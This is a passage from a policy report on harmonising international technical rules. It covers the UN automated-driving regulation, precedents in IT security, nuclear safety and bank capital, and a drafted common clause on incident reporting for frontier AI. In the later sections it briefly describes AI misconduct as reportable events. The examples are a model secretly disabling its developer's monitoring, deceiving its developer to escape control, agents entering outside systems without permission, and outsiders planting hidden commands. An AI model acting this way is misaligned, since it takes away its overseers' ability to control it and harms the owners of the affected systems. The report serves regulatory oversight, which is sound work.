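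Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States each supplied a co-chair for the group. Its four secretaries came from American and Japanese automotive bodies, the international carmakers' association OICA, and SAE International, which writes voluntary engineering standards. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE also made its own proposals, for example on the accreditation of quality management.

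It is harder to establish which national rules went into the UN text. A 2022 European Union regulation already covered safety management systems, traffic scenarios, validation by simulation and the reporting of data from vehicles in use. The UN text covers the same subjects, but the overlap alone does not show how much the drafters borrowed. They also drew on the forum's earlier work, including provisions on data recorders. OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA said the UN text built on established international standards.

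Merging national rules listed in the Compendium is the treaty's most elaborate procedure, but it seems to have contributed little to the draft on automated driving, the treaty's most relevant product for AI. The renewal requests that GlobalAutoRegs has recorded since 2020 concern subjects such as lamps, brakes and emissions, not automated driving. The draft also had a cost-benefit section, as one would expect of a new rule under Article 6.3.

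In China, the global draft evidently began to shape national law before anyone had voted on it. China's delegate told the working party in January 2026 that the country was preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to the meeting record published with the proposal, UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

### What the regulation requires

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers have to show that it poses no unreasonable risk, and the regulation gives them four main duties:

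- **Safety management.** The manufacturer runs an audited system for managing safety throughout the life of the product, from development to use on the road.
- **Testing.** It tests the driving system in simulation, on a track and in real traffic. The simulation tools themselves have to meet criteria for credibility.
- **A safety case.** It submits a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.
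- **Monitoring.** It tracks how the system performs after sale and reports the results. The vehicle records safety-relevant data for this purpose.

The safety case connects the other parts. A manufacturer might claim that its system avoids pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars at night. It would break this into smaller claims that the sensors detect a person at a certain distance, the software predicts where the person is going, and the brakes respond in time. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as simulation runs or track tests with dummies. The manufacturer also has to state its assumptions, such as that the system only operates on streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h. An assessor then looks for claims without evidence and evidence that doesn't support its claim, such as a simulation that nobody has compared with a real street.

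Japan's delegate told the forum in March that the regulation relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The record of this statement appears with UNECE's draft guidance on the regulation, *ADS* (2026). This approach fits only loosely with Article 4, which requires a test method for demonstrating compliance, so the forum must read "test method" broadly enough to include an expert's review of an argument.

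The disadvantage of a safety case is that two competent experts can read it and disagree. Such disagreement matters most under the 1958 agreement, where approval by one lenient authority would open every other member's market. In January, Switzerland asked whether certain powers in the draft also belonged to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The United Kingdom's delegate answered that the clause applied only to the authority granting the approval.

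### What the forum says about AI

The requirements, as UNECE and NHTSA summarise them, apply to the driving system as a whole, whether engineers wrote the software by hand or trained it on data. The draft did contain a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, which the industry associations CLEPA and OICA proposed clarifying in *ADS* (2025).

The forum has dealt with AI mainly in a separate, slow-moving line of work. Its experts were still discussing definitions in January 2022. A 2023 draft resolution recorded by UNECE recommended that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment, and that software updates from AI functions not significantly change certified functions without a new certification. In March 2025 the forum discussed a proposal for a dedicated group on AI. According to UNECE, the proposal noted that approval authorities and their technical services lacked a frame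 of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI.

By June 2026 the group had produced UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, which, as a reference document, creates no duties. It identifies seven risks that affect a whole system throughout its life, including poor documentation, inadequate governance within the company and gradual drift in the company's processes. It also lists risks at particular stages, such as data management, training and monitoring in use. Its methods for managing these risks draw on voluntary standards, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 on vehicle safety and ISO 23894 on AI risk, and on the UN regulations for cybersecurity and software updates.

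According to another document from the forum, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, a regulated safety system does not keep learning in the field. If a manufacturer retrains the system, the result counts as a new version, which must be validated and assessed again before the manufacturer distributes it as a controlled update. This keeps the product on the road identical to the one an assessor examined.

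### The last brackets and the votes

The drafts still contained square brackets in March 2026, three months before the vote. The ones on record look minor. Some surrounded blanks for the regulation's number, and another, in an annex to the global regulation, marked a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared, at which a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about three and a half seconds. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), by June the drafters had removed the brackets and amended the specifications for data recording and for what the system does when it can no longer drive normally.

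At a final review in May, the experts noticed that the group had left out the agreed content of one working paper, and they prepared revisions. They also considered a proposal from Sentient Futures, an animal welfare non-profit, to count animals as road users. The draft already required systems to handle animal behaviour, but some experts asked whether the wider definition would make cars respond to insects. The experts postponed the question to a July meeting. The group would continue after the vote, so the unresolved definition did not have to delay the whole text.

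According to UNECE's record of the session, Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States voted for the global regulation, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, though AFP counted 13 votes in favour. Under the 1958 agreement, more than half of the 62 parties took part and approved the regulation unanimously.

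The 1958 regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027, because the UN's formal notice to the parties is dated 30 July and starts a six-month objection period. Press reports gave different dates, and UN News expected entry into force within about a month. Thirteen of the 62 parties would have to object to stop the regulation. The global regulation entered the registry on the day of the vote, but it binds no manufacturer until a government acts on it. Governments that voted for it and have not decided by June 2027 must submit their first progress reports that August.

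### What the forum left for later

UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) is meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the requirements consistently, without adding obligations. The draft explains how to structure a safety case and judge the credibility of a simulation, and includes templates for reporting incidents, with thresholds for what counts as critical. Some governments wanted to finish it early, while others worried that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, which could leave authorities applying the 1958 regulation for several weeks with only draft guidance.

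The forum has extended the drafting group's mandate by three years. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the plan for this second phase includes at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in October 2026 the United Kingdom circulated initial ideas for approving a driving system separately from the vehicle that contains it. Separate approval would raise the question of how to divide responsibility along the supply chain, which also arises when one company builds a product on another company's AI model.

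Existing rules also needed changes because many assumed that a vehicle had a driver. According to UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), expert groups submitted 92 amendments to 88 regulations and left urban shuttles and delivery robots for possible later work. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the two new regulations but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

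### How far the precedent reaches

The American vote is surprising because the United States had rejected global governance of AI only four months earlier. Yet it supported a global regulation on driverless cars that it had helped write with China. It seems willing to accept common technical rules if the subject is narrow, its own agencies make the final decision and its industry wants the rules. Carmakers wanted a global regulation because they feared that a vehicle developed for one market could be shut out of others. AI developers have less to gain because their models already reach most foreign customers without anyone's approval.

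Drafters of standards for frontier models could use much of the procedure with few changes. They could keep a public list of candidate rules, explain in writing why they rejected an alternative, and require governments that vote for a text to report what they did with it. They could also write one set of technical requirements for states with different systems of approval. The safety case should be useful for frontier models too, since it was useful for cars precisely because no single test was good enough.

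The content is much harder to transfer. A driving system performs one task, and its manufacturer can specify the roads, speeds and weather it is meant for. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything customers will do with it. A safety case for such a model would have to cover deliberate misuse and uses nobody has thought of yet, so an assessor would find it much harder to tell whether something was missing.

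The competent human driver is also a convenient benchmark, and frontier models have no general equivalent. For ordinary work, such as writing software, drafters could compare a model's error rate with a professional's. For dangerous capabilities, matching a professional is the problem, because a model that can help with a biological weapon as well as a competent virologist could is unsafe. Drafters would need a different standard for these capabilities, such as how much the model adds to what a malicious user could do without it, and this is harder to measure than whether a car brakes in time.

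Monitoring after sale works well for cars because minor failures are frequent and visible. A fleet that brakes too late will have many near misses and small collisions, and these can reveal the fault before it has killed many people. Some failures of AI models are also frequent and visible, but a developer may never learn that a customer used its model to prepare an attack, and the first serious case could be very large. For those risks, the evidence has to come from tests before release, so the safety case would have to rely on such tests more than it does for cars.

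The forum's rule about retraining would be useful but incomplete. A frontier developer could treat every retrained model as a new version that needs a fresh assessment. But new tools or longer-lasting memory also change a model's behaviour, without any retraining. A rule on versions would therefore have to specify which of those changes count as a new version.

Finally, the vehicle regulation relies on authorities and technical services that have approved cars for decades, and even they did not know how to audit AI development. Most governments have no comparable body for frontier models. A small coalition could pool its assessors, but it would still have to tell them what a safety case for a frontier model must prove. The vehicle regulation used human drivers as its benchmark, but an AI regulation would have to set its own, probably for each risk separately.

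## Ways of merging national rules, and how they have worked

The 1998 vehicle agreement requires experts to review existing rules and explain their choices, but it does not specify how to combine those rules into one text. Drafters have four basic methods. They can take one country's rule as the base, keep only what all the rules share, take the strictest version of each element, or write a common core with optional additions.

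### The four methods on an invented example

Suppose three states regulate the release of frontier models. Each requires the developer to notify a regulator some days in advance. States A and B also require tests by independent teams and require developers to keep the test logs as evidence. State C requires developers to delete the logs because they may contain personal data.

| | Notice before release | Independent test teams | Test logs |
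|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10 days | 2 | Keep for at least 5 years |
| State B | 30 days | 1 | Keep for at least 2 years |
| State C | 60 days | None | Delete within 3 years |
| **State B's rule as the base** | 30 days | 1 | Keep for at least 2 years |
| **Only what all share** | 10 days | None | No rule |
| **Strictest version of each** | 60 days | 2 | Keep for 5 years and delete within 3 |
| **Core with options** | 10 days, with an option of 30 or 60 | 1, with an option of 2 | Each state picks one of the three rules |

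Using State B's rule as the base gives a coherent text, because one legislature wrote all of it to work together. State B has nothing to change, but State A has to lengthen its notice period, and State C has to introduce independent testing, which its regulator has never supervised. State B's log rule happens to be compatible with State C's, since a developer can delete its logs after two and a half years and satisfy both.

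If the standard keeps only the rules that all three states share, its only requirement is ten days' notice. All three already comply, so they have no reason to object, but the standard doesn't make anyone safer. It is still of some use to a fourth state that has no law and wants a minimum to start from.

Taking the strictest version of each rule has a clear meaning only when the versions lie on a single scale. A sixty-day notice period is stricter than a ten-day one, but keeping logs for five years is neither stricter nor laxer than deleting them within three, and no developer can do both. Even where the method works, it can produce a combination that nobody has tried. No state in the example has combined two test teams with a sixty-day notice period, and complying with both would cost more than complying with any of the original laws.

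The core in the last row includes one independent team, which is more than State C requires, so the drafters would have to persuade State C to accept it. The options also allow 18 versions of the text, because there are three notice periods, two numbers of teams and three log rules to choose from. A developer that sells in all three states may face much the same duties as before, though in a common vocabulary.

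### IT security: a catalogue with options

Governments wrote the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, as a core with options. NIST's *Common Criteria* (1998), a bulletin from the US standards institute, describes the standard's source texts. The US National Security Agency wrote the oldest, known as the Orange Book, in the early 1980s. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom developed a European set, which the European Commission published in 1991. In early 1993 Canada published criteria that combined the two, and the United States published a draft, the Federal Criteria, with the same aim. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, notes that companies had to go through both an American and a European evaluation.

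The governments meant to merge these texts quickly. Their plan, in an appendix to NIST's *Federal Criteria Workshop Proceedings*, gave a board of three North Americans and three Europeans six months to write a first draft, and they expected to finish in spring 1994. The board was to start from a draft that ISO had been working on since 1990, rather than from any country's criteria. It was to add the best parts of the national texts and avoid inventing criteria of its own.

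The work took nearly five years. The board finished version 1.0 in January 1996, and the partners used it in trial evaluations. A second board then rewrote the text extensively in response to the trials and a public review. Version 2.0 followed in April 1998, and ISO published it as an international standard in 1999.

Much of the disagreement was about assurance, the grounds for believing that a security feature works. The European criteria had a fixed set of levels, from lowest to highest, while the American draft had 28 separate components and no fixed levels. The final text has both a catalogue of components and seven ready-made packages of them, called evaluation assurance levels. The drafters also kept two kinds of document that had seemed to compete. A group of customers, such as banks, uses a protection profile to set out what it needs from a type of product, and a manufacturer uses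 a security target to state what its own product does.

Agreement was easier because hardly anyone had to give up a concept. The main loss was that earlier results did not carry over exactly. The upper six levels roughly match Orange Book classes, but NIST warned that the mappings were not exact.

Suppliers at the 1993 workshop had foreseen that so many options would cause problems. One of them predicted that the more protection profiles there were, the less successful the standard would be, because each new profile would split a market that was already weak. NIST later advised users not to depart from the catalogue or the standard levels without good reason, because other countries might then refuse to accept the result.

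Countries that shared a text could still reach different results. Julian Straw, a British evaluator, told the workshop that evaluators and certifiers in Germany and the UK had already interpreted parts of the European criteria differently. He wanted a common evaluation method alongside the criteria, and the partners later wrote one.

The merger succeeded as a trade arrangement. Six of the seven partner organisations signed a mutual recognition arrangement in October 1998. By 2015, according to Lipner's count, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more accepted the results.

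The effect on security was disappointing. Lipner, who is not a neutral source because he was a Microsoft security executive, writes that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. He adds that the member governments eventually found no benefit in detailed examinations that required extensive design documents. According to Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised the American scheme for having no evidence that evaluation improved products. It also found that evaluations took so long that agencies could often buy only older versions of what they needed. Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins University, one of the scheme's main critics, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that the scheme was sound but not cost-effective.

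In 2014 the American scheme replaced broad evaluations of operating systems with tightly specified tests of particular features. NIAP (2023), which runs the scheme, says testing against protection profiles is faster, cheaper and more predictable. This may well be true, but the claim comes from a brochure for vendors.

The excessive paperwork carried over from earlier American evaluations. The Orange Book required little documentation at its lower levels, but Lipner describes how American evaluators came to insist on design documents anyway, and early Common Criteria evaluations continued the practice. Participants in the 1993 workshop had warned that commercial users saw little value in lengthy third-party evaluations. But the board had been told to combine the existing criteria, so it had little reason to ask whether this kind of evaluation made products safer.

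### Nuclear safety: collecting everyone's rules first

The IAEA began its Nuclear Safety Standards programme in 1974. *IAEA program for the preparation of safety codes and guides* describes a plan to produce, between 1975 and 1980, five codes of practice with minimum requirements and about 50 guides on how to meet them. The documents would be recommendations, because national authorities still made the decisions on safety.

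No country supplied the base text here either. The agency considered a full picture of national practice a precondition for drafting a guide, as Servant and Iansiti, in *The IAEA Plans for Establishing Safety Codes and Guides*, explain. Iansiti, in *Safety Codes and Guides for Nuclear Power Plants*, gives the timetable for a single document:

1. The agency spent about five months collecting published rules, unpublished material and questionnaires that national experts had filled in.
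2. A small working group wrote a preliminary draft by the seventh month.
3. A technical committee of 10 to 12 experts revised it, and a senior advisory group reviewed it by the fourteenth month.
4. Member states received the draft in the eighteenth month. The committees dealt with their comments, and the agency published the document in the twenty-fifth.

The twelve members of the senior group came from countries where nuclear regulation was already well developed. A few governments therefore strongly influenced the result, even though none of their regulations was the official starting point.

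In *Nuclear Safety Standards (NUSS) Programme*, Iansiti and Konstantinov report that the experts began by setting out how their countries' approaches differed, and could usually find common ground. For example, the drafters of the guide on inspecting plants in service identified basic inspection requirements for all four types of reactor it covers, despite important differences in design. Where the experts could not agree on one approach, they often recorded several as acceptable. Iansiti and Konstantinov concede that some detail was lost. Most governments found the drafts detailed enough, but some asked for documents more like manuals.

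The programme ran well behind schedule. In 1978 the agency was only about to publish two codes that the committees had finished two years earlier. The delay arose partly because translators had to preserve the exact meaning of every technical term. IAEA's *An Overview of the Nuclear Safety Standards (NUSS) Programme* then forecast completion by 1982. Iansiti, in *Top safety issues, NUSS reviewed*, reports that the work was still not quite finished after 11 years. By then it comprised 63 documents and more than 2,000 pages, and had cost the agency about $10 million, not counting what member states spent.

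Few governments adopted the result as law. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* cites a 1983 survey in which nine countries said they had officially endorsed the standards or used them as a regulatory requirement. Three of the nine, Portugal, Thailand and Turkey, had no operating nuclear power plants. Another 19 countries used the standards as a source of information for regulations or training, and two did not use them.

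One reason was that the standards did not fit easily with the rules that came with the reactors. A country that bought a reactor had to deal with the supplier country's detailed regulations for that type, while the IAEA's guides were general enough to cover several types. Participants at a 1984 symposium could only suggest working out how the two related case by case.

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, some governments wanted binding nuclear safety standards. The IAEA's director general thought that some of the standards could become binding minimum rules. The United States resisted, arguing that negotiators would settle on the "lowest common denominator". This is a reasonable fear about a minimum that everyone must accept, but the United States could still have kept stricter rules at home.

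The agency revised the five codes in 1988 and kept them voluntary. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Matters Relating to Nuclear Safety* (1990) summarises replies from 26 countries. Those still building a regulatory system used the revised codes extensively. Those with well-developed systems used them less, and most said their own rules were generally consistent with the codes, although the agency noted that such phrases left room for interpretation. On this evidence, the programme was a good source of law for newcomers but changed little in the leading nuclear states, and its effect on accidents is much harder to establish.

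### Bank capital: a base text from two countries

For the Basel accord of 1988, a few powerful states wrote the base text and invited the others to amend it. The accord set a minimum for bank capital, the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses before depositors lose anything. In January 1987 the Bank of England and the American federal bank regulators published a joint proposal to measure capital against assets weighted by risk. The Basel Committee, whose members were central banks and supervisors from a dozen industrial countries, issued its own draft that December and the final text in July 1988. The multilateral stage took about eighteen months, far less than in computer security or nuclear safety.

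Britain and the United States had considerable leverage because large foreign banks needed to operate in London and New York. The banks' home governments therefore had good reason to negotiate before the two countries settled the terms alone. The subject was also narrow, and the committee's members already knew one another.

The accord required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A $100 loan to a company counted in full, so the bank needed $8 of capital behind it. A typical home mortgage of the same size counted at half its value and needed $4, while a loan to the government of a rich country needed none. The committee kept the idea of risk weights from the joint proposal but added a second tier of lower-quality capital. Each national authority could choose which permitted items to accept in that tier. One permitted item was up to 45% of the unrealised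 gains on a bank's shareholdings, which suited Japanese banks because they owned a lot of stock.

Well over a hundred countries eventually adopted some version of the accord. Capital ratios at large banks rose in the years after 1988, although economists disagree about how much of the rise the accord caused. Its weaknesses came partly from the simple weights and partly from the concessions. A loan to a failing company required no more capital than a loan to a sound one, so banks could take more risk without holding more capital. When Japanese share prices collapsed after 1989, the unrealised gains shrank just as the banks needed them. The committee replaced the accord with a more complicated one in 2004.

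None of these three groups took the strictest version of every element. Doing so would have required each state to tighten some of its own rules, probably to the disadvantage of its own companies.

### The argument for starting from national rules

The case for reuse has three explicit premises and one that its supporters usually leave unstated:

1. People have tested a rule that is already in force.
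2. It is lawful in at least one country.
3. At least one regulator understands it.
4. Merging it with other rules preserves these advantages.

If all four hold, drafters who start from national rules will make fewer mistakes than drafters who start from nothing.

The first premise is ambiguous, because a rule may have been tested for whether people can follow it but not for whether it prevents harm. By 1993 American evaluators had applied the Orange Book for about a decade and knew how to run an evaluation, but this experience did not show that the products they evaluated resisted attack. A recent law may not have passed even the easier test. If a reporting duty has applied for six months and no company has filed a report, the regulator has learned very little about whether the duty works. The consultation before the law provides some evidence, but it mostly records what people expected to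 happen.

A rule's lawfulness at home is an advantage only for the state that wrote it. In the invented example, State A's requirement to keep logs is illegal in State C. Real drafters have met milder versions of this problem. Participants in the 1993 workshop pointed out that laws in some countries, such as Germany, prescribed particular security criteria. Two of the countries that replied to the IAEA in 1990 had adopted several of the agency's codes with small changes, some of them to fit other national laws.

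Regulators' understanding of the rules is somewhat easier to transfer between countries, because regulators can train one another. But that understanding is quickly lost if a country adopts the text without help from the people who know how to apply it. British and German officials interpreted the same European criteria differently, even though both countries had helped write them.

The remaining premise, about merging, is the weakest. Adopting one country's rule whole preserves most of what its regulator has learned. Combining a deadline from one law with a testing duty from another produces a new rule, and experience with each part is only partial evidence of how the combination will work. The Common Criteria partners took this problem seriously enough to run trial evaluations, and they rewrote the text partly because of the results.

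Reusing national rules also favors the country that legislates first. Its concepts become the common vocabulary, and its companies have already paid to comply. At the 1993 workshop, industry and other participants pressed for the new criteria to preserve their investment in products built to the Orange Book. Governments that expect a merger have a reason to pass a law quickly so that it will be considered. A generous admission rule, like the one for the vehicle agreement's Compendium of Candidates, stops one early law from excluding the rest, but it doesn't help countries that have no law to nominate. The IAEA's questionnaires partly address this, because experts can describe what their country does in practice even if no statute requires it.

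The most serious objection is that the rules being merged may all omit the same danger. Drafters who compare rules notice where they differ, so the comparison won't reveal a shared omission, and the merged text will make it look like an international consensus. In the nuclear programme, accidents that badly damage a reactor's core began to play a larger role in some countries' safety work after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, according to Iansiti. The IAEA had finished its collation for the first codes years earlier. After Chernobyl, expert groups asked it to review the standards again, in areas such as fire prevention and firefighting.

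Agreement among national laws is even weaker evidence when legislatures have copied from one another. If five laws have the same gap, one legislature may have made the mistake and the other four copied it. Drafters should find out where each clause came from before they count its popularity in its favour.

Supporters of reuse can reply that people drafting from scratch may also overlook dangers, including ones that a regulator has learned about from experience, and will probably take longer. This is a good reply for definitions, forms and procedures, where having the same rule is valuable in itself and a mediocre choice does limited damage. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) similarly distinguishes differences in values, which are hard to reconcile, from minor discrepancies, which are only burdensome to coordinate. Merging is well suited to the minor discrepancies.

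The reply is much less convincing for tests and thresholds that are supposed to prevent harm. A government that nominates such a rule should have to show what happened when it applied the rule, and a rule without that evidence should count as a proposal. Drafters also need to look for dangers that none of the collected rules addresses. They could do this most easily while they are still collecting rules, by asking each regulator which failures its own law would have missed.

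## Existing AI laws as raw material: a clause on incident reporting

Governments that want to merge their rules on frontier models have only a handful of laws to draw on, and most of these took effect less than two years ago. Incident reporting is a convenient clause to try first because several of the laws already contain a version of it, and AI agents caused enough incidents in 2026 to test a draft on.

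### The candidate rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is a good place to start because it is short and specific. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training. *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, groups the law's main duties into a published safety framework, a report before each release, and incident reports. Drafters could also draw on four other laws.

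| Rule | Applies from | Main duties that bear on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers |
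| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks over the model's life, keep a system for handling incidents, give the science ministry the results |
| China's interim measures on generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | Pass a security assessment before offering services that can sway public opinion, remove illegal content and report it |

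Illinois' SB 315 is another candidate. China also has a formally voluntary national standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654.

Risk assessment is the most common duty, although China's version is largely about the content a service might show the public. The EU, California and New York require incident reports. California and New York also require a published framework, while the EU's duty to write one comes from a voluntary code of practice that supplements the Act. The EU imposes security as a direct duty, while California requires a large developer to describe how it protects its model weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to copy the model) and to follow that description.

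Independent audit is much less developed. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it uses outside assessors and how involved they were with each model, but it doesn't require the developer to hire any. The duty to remove illegal content appears only in the Chinese measures.

More laws are on the way. In the United States, a White House task force said in October 2026 that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the law. Australia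 plans a reporting duty after an incident of its own.

Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco (2024), in *AI Robustness, Security and Safety*, compared national AI rules and found detailed differences even between jurisdictions that impose the same requirement. Chin, Raho and colleagues (2025), in *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, warn that a shared vocabulary can only partly resolve such differences, because even "security" has no universally accepted definition. A drafter therefore has to compare the clauses themselves rather than rely on a table showing which laws share a requirement.

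### Two reporting duties side by side

In 2026, the EU and California had the most detailed incident-reporting duties in force for frontier models. The EU's AI Act requires only that developers report "without undue delay". The deadlines in days come from the code of practice, which a developer may use to show that it complies with the Act.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
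|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | A "serious incident" that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | A "critical safety incident": theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; or some kinds of deception of the developer by its own model |
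| Start of the clock | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | The developer discovers the incident |
| First report | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Later reports | An update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | The developer may amend its report |
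| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | The public records law does not apply; the office publishes anonymised totals every year from 2027 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

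California's definition depends heavily on the term "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

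The statute defines its central term in two ways. For developers' reports, the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. In the chapter on whistleblowers, theft also counts if it damages property. Since definitions can differ even within one law, drafters who compare laws from several countries should not assume that a term means the same thing in each.

The penalty also covers fewer companies than the reporting duty. Every frontier developer in California has to report incidents, but the civil penalty applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a very large model and hides an incident breaks the law without risking the fine.

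New York will require a report within 72 hours. South Korea's act requires a system for responding to incidents but sets no comparable deadline for reporting them. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, place a related duty on network operators rather than AI developers. An ordinary operator has four hours to report a major incident on its network to the provincial internet regulator. If an AI agent caused such an incident by breaking into a Chinese hospital's computers, the hospital would have to report it, whether or not the agent's developer knew about it.

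### Wording, strictness and purpose

Some of the differences are only wording. "Becomes aware" and "discovers" probably mean much the same thing, and a common text could use either if it defined the term. Most differences in the fields on a reporting form are just as easy to settle, because no government has a reason of principle to object to, for example, a field for the model's name. California's form has four fields: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of the model. The EU code adds the model involved, the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause.

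Adding fields would also help fill gaps in current disclosures. Manifold, an AI security company, examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents caused harm their operators had not intended. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the root cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Manifold has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but anyone can check a public disclosure for a version number.

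Deadlines differ in strictness, but a developer that reports everything within 24 hours meets California's, New York's and the EU's. However, an early report is often wrong. Within a day, a developer may know that its agent reached an outside server but not what the agent did there.

The definitions of an incident are harder to rank, because each covers cases that the other leaves out. Suppose a medical chatbot gives a patient bad advice and the patient dies. Under the EU Act this could be a serious incident, with ten days to report it under the code. In California it would not normally be reportable, because nobody lost control of the model and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Suppose instead that a model secretly disables its developer's monitoring during ordinary work, and no harm follows. In California the developer would have to report this if it demonstrated a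 materially greater risk of catastrophe. In the EU the developer would probably not have to report it, because the definition there requires harm.

These gaps exist because the laws have different purposes. California's legislature wanted early warning that models had acquired dangerous capabilities. The EU Act treats AI more like other regulated products, so its reports cover injuries and corrective measures. The Chinese measures aim to control content and protect networks. Australia owns a system that an agent entered, so its interest is in learning of the intrusion in time to secure the system.

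Definitions written for different purposes can still be merged. A developer can report both the chatbot death and the disabled monitoring, so a common definition can include both. This is the strictest-version method from the previous section, and it works here because the items on the lists do not conflict. Rules on recipients and secrecy are harder to merge, because a report meant to warn other companies has to circulate, while a report that describes an unrepaired security flaw in a hospital's server should reach very few people.

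### A common clause

The draft below combines the EU's and California's definitions, takes deadlines from California and New York, and adds duties that neither the EU nor California imposes.

> 1. *Scope.* This clause applies to any developer that offers a frontier model in a participating state. It covers all of that developer's frontier models, including those it is still training, testing or using internally.
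>
> 2. *Reportable incident.* A reportable incident is an event in which
>    - a) a model causes or materially contributes to a death, a serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious violation of a person's legal rights;
>    - b) a model enters, alters or disrupts a computer system without the system owner's permission;
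>    - c) a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, or disables the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour; or
>    - d) anyone copies or alters a model's weights without permission.
>
> 3. *Notice.* Within 72 hours of first having reasonable grounds to believe that an incident has occurred, the developer shall notify the owner of any affected system and the contact point of each participating state where the incident had effects. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours.
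>
> 4. *Report.* Within 15 days of first having those grounds, the developer shall send those contact points a report on the common form. It shall correct the report when it learns more.
>
> 5. *Contact points.* Each participating state shall maintain one contact point, staffed at all hours. The contact point shall keep reports confidential, may share them with other contact points that accept the same duty, and shall publish an anonymised summary every year.
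>
> 6. *Stricter option.* A participating state may also require developers to
>    - a) report near misses, meaning unintended actions outside the test environment that fall short of a reportable incident; and
>    - b) check the records of their agents' actions on outside systems within 30 days of each action.

Paragraph 1 makes the duty a condition of selling in a participating state, so that it applies to American developers even if the United States does not join. The paragraph covers internal models because several of the 2026 incidents happened during testing.

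Restricting the clause to frontier models is a compromise that leaves a serious gap. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the public also needs independent reports on smaller and open models. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. But a developer often cannot see what happens to a model that people run on their own computers, so a clause for those models would need a different reporter, perhaps the person who runs the agent or the owner of the damaged system.

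The definition in paragraph 2 deliberately does not depend on why the model acted. The American agencies' voluntary practices are narrower. A security executive points out in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that if an outsider provokes an action by planting hidden commands in the text the model reads, the practices treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside what they call a control incident. This distinction makes sense for a developer that wants to know whether training went wrong, but the owner of the damaged system needs to hear about the damage either way.

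Item (b) requires no injury or damage, so it would produce more reports than California's rule. The same executive said that four companies disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and put the true number at more than 80. About half reached an outside party. Regulators could read that many reports, although the number will rise as companies get better at detecting incidents and run more agents.

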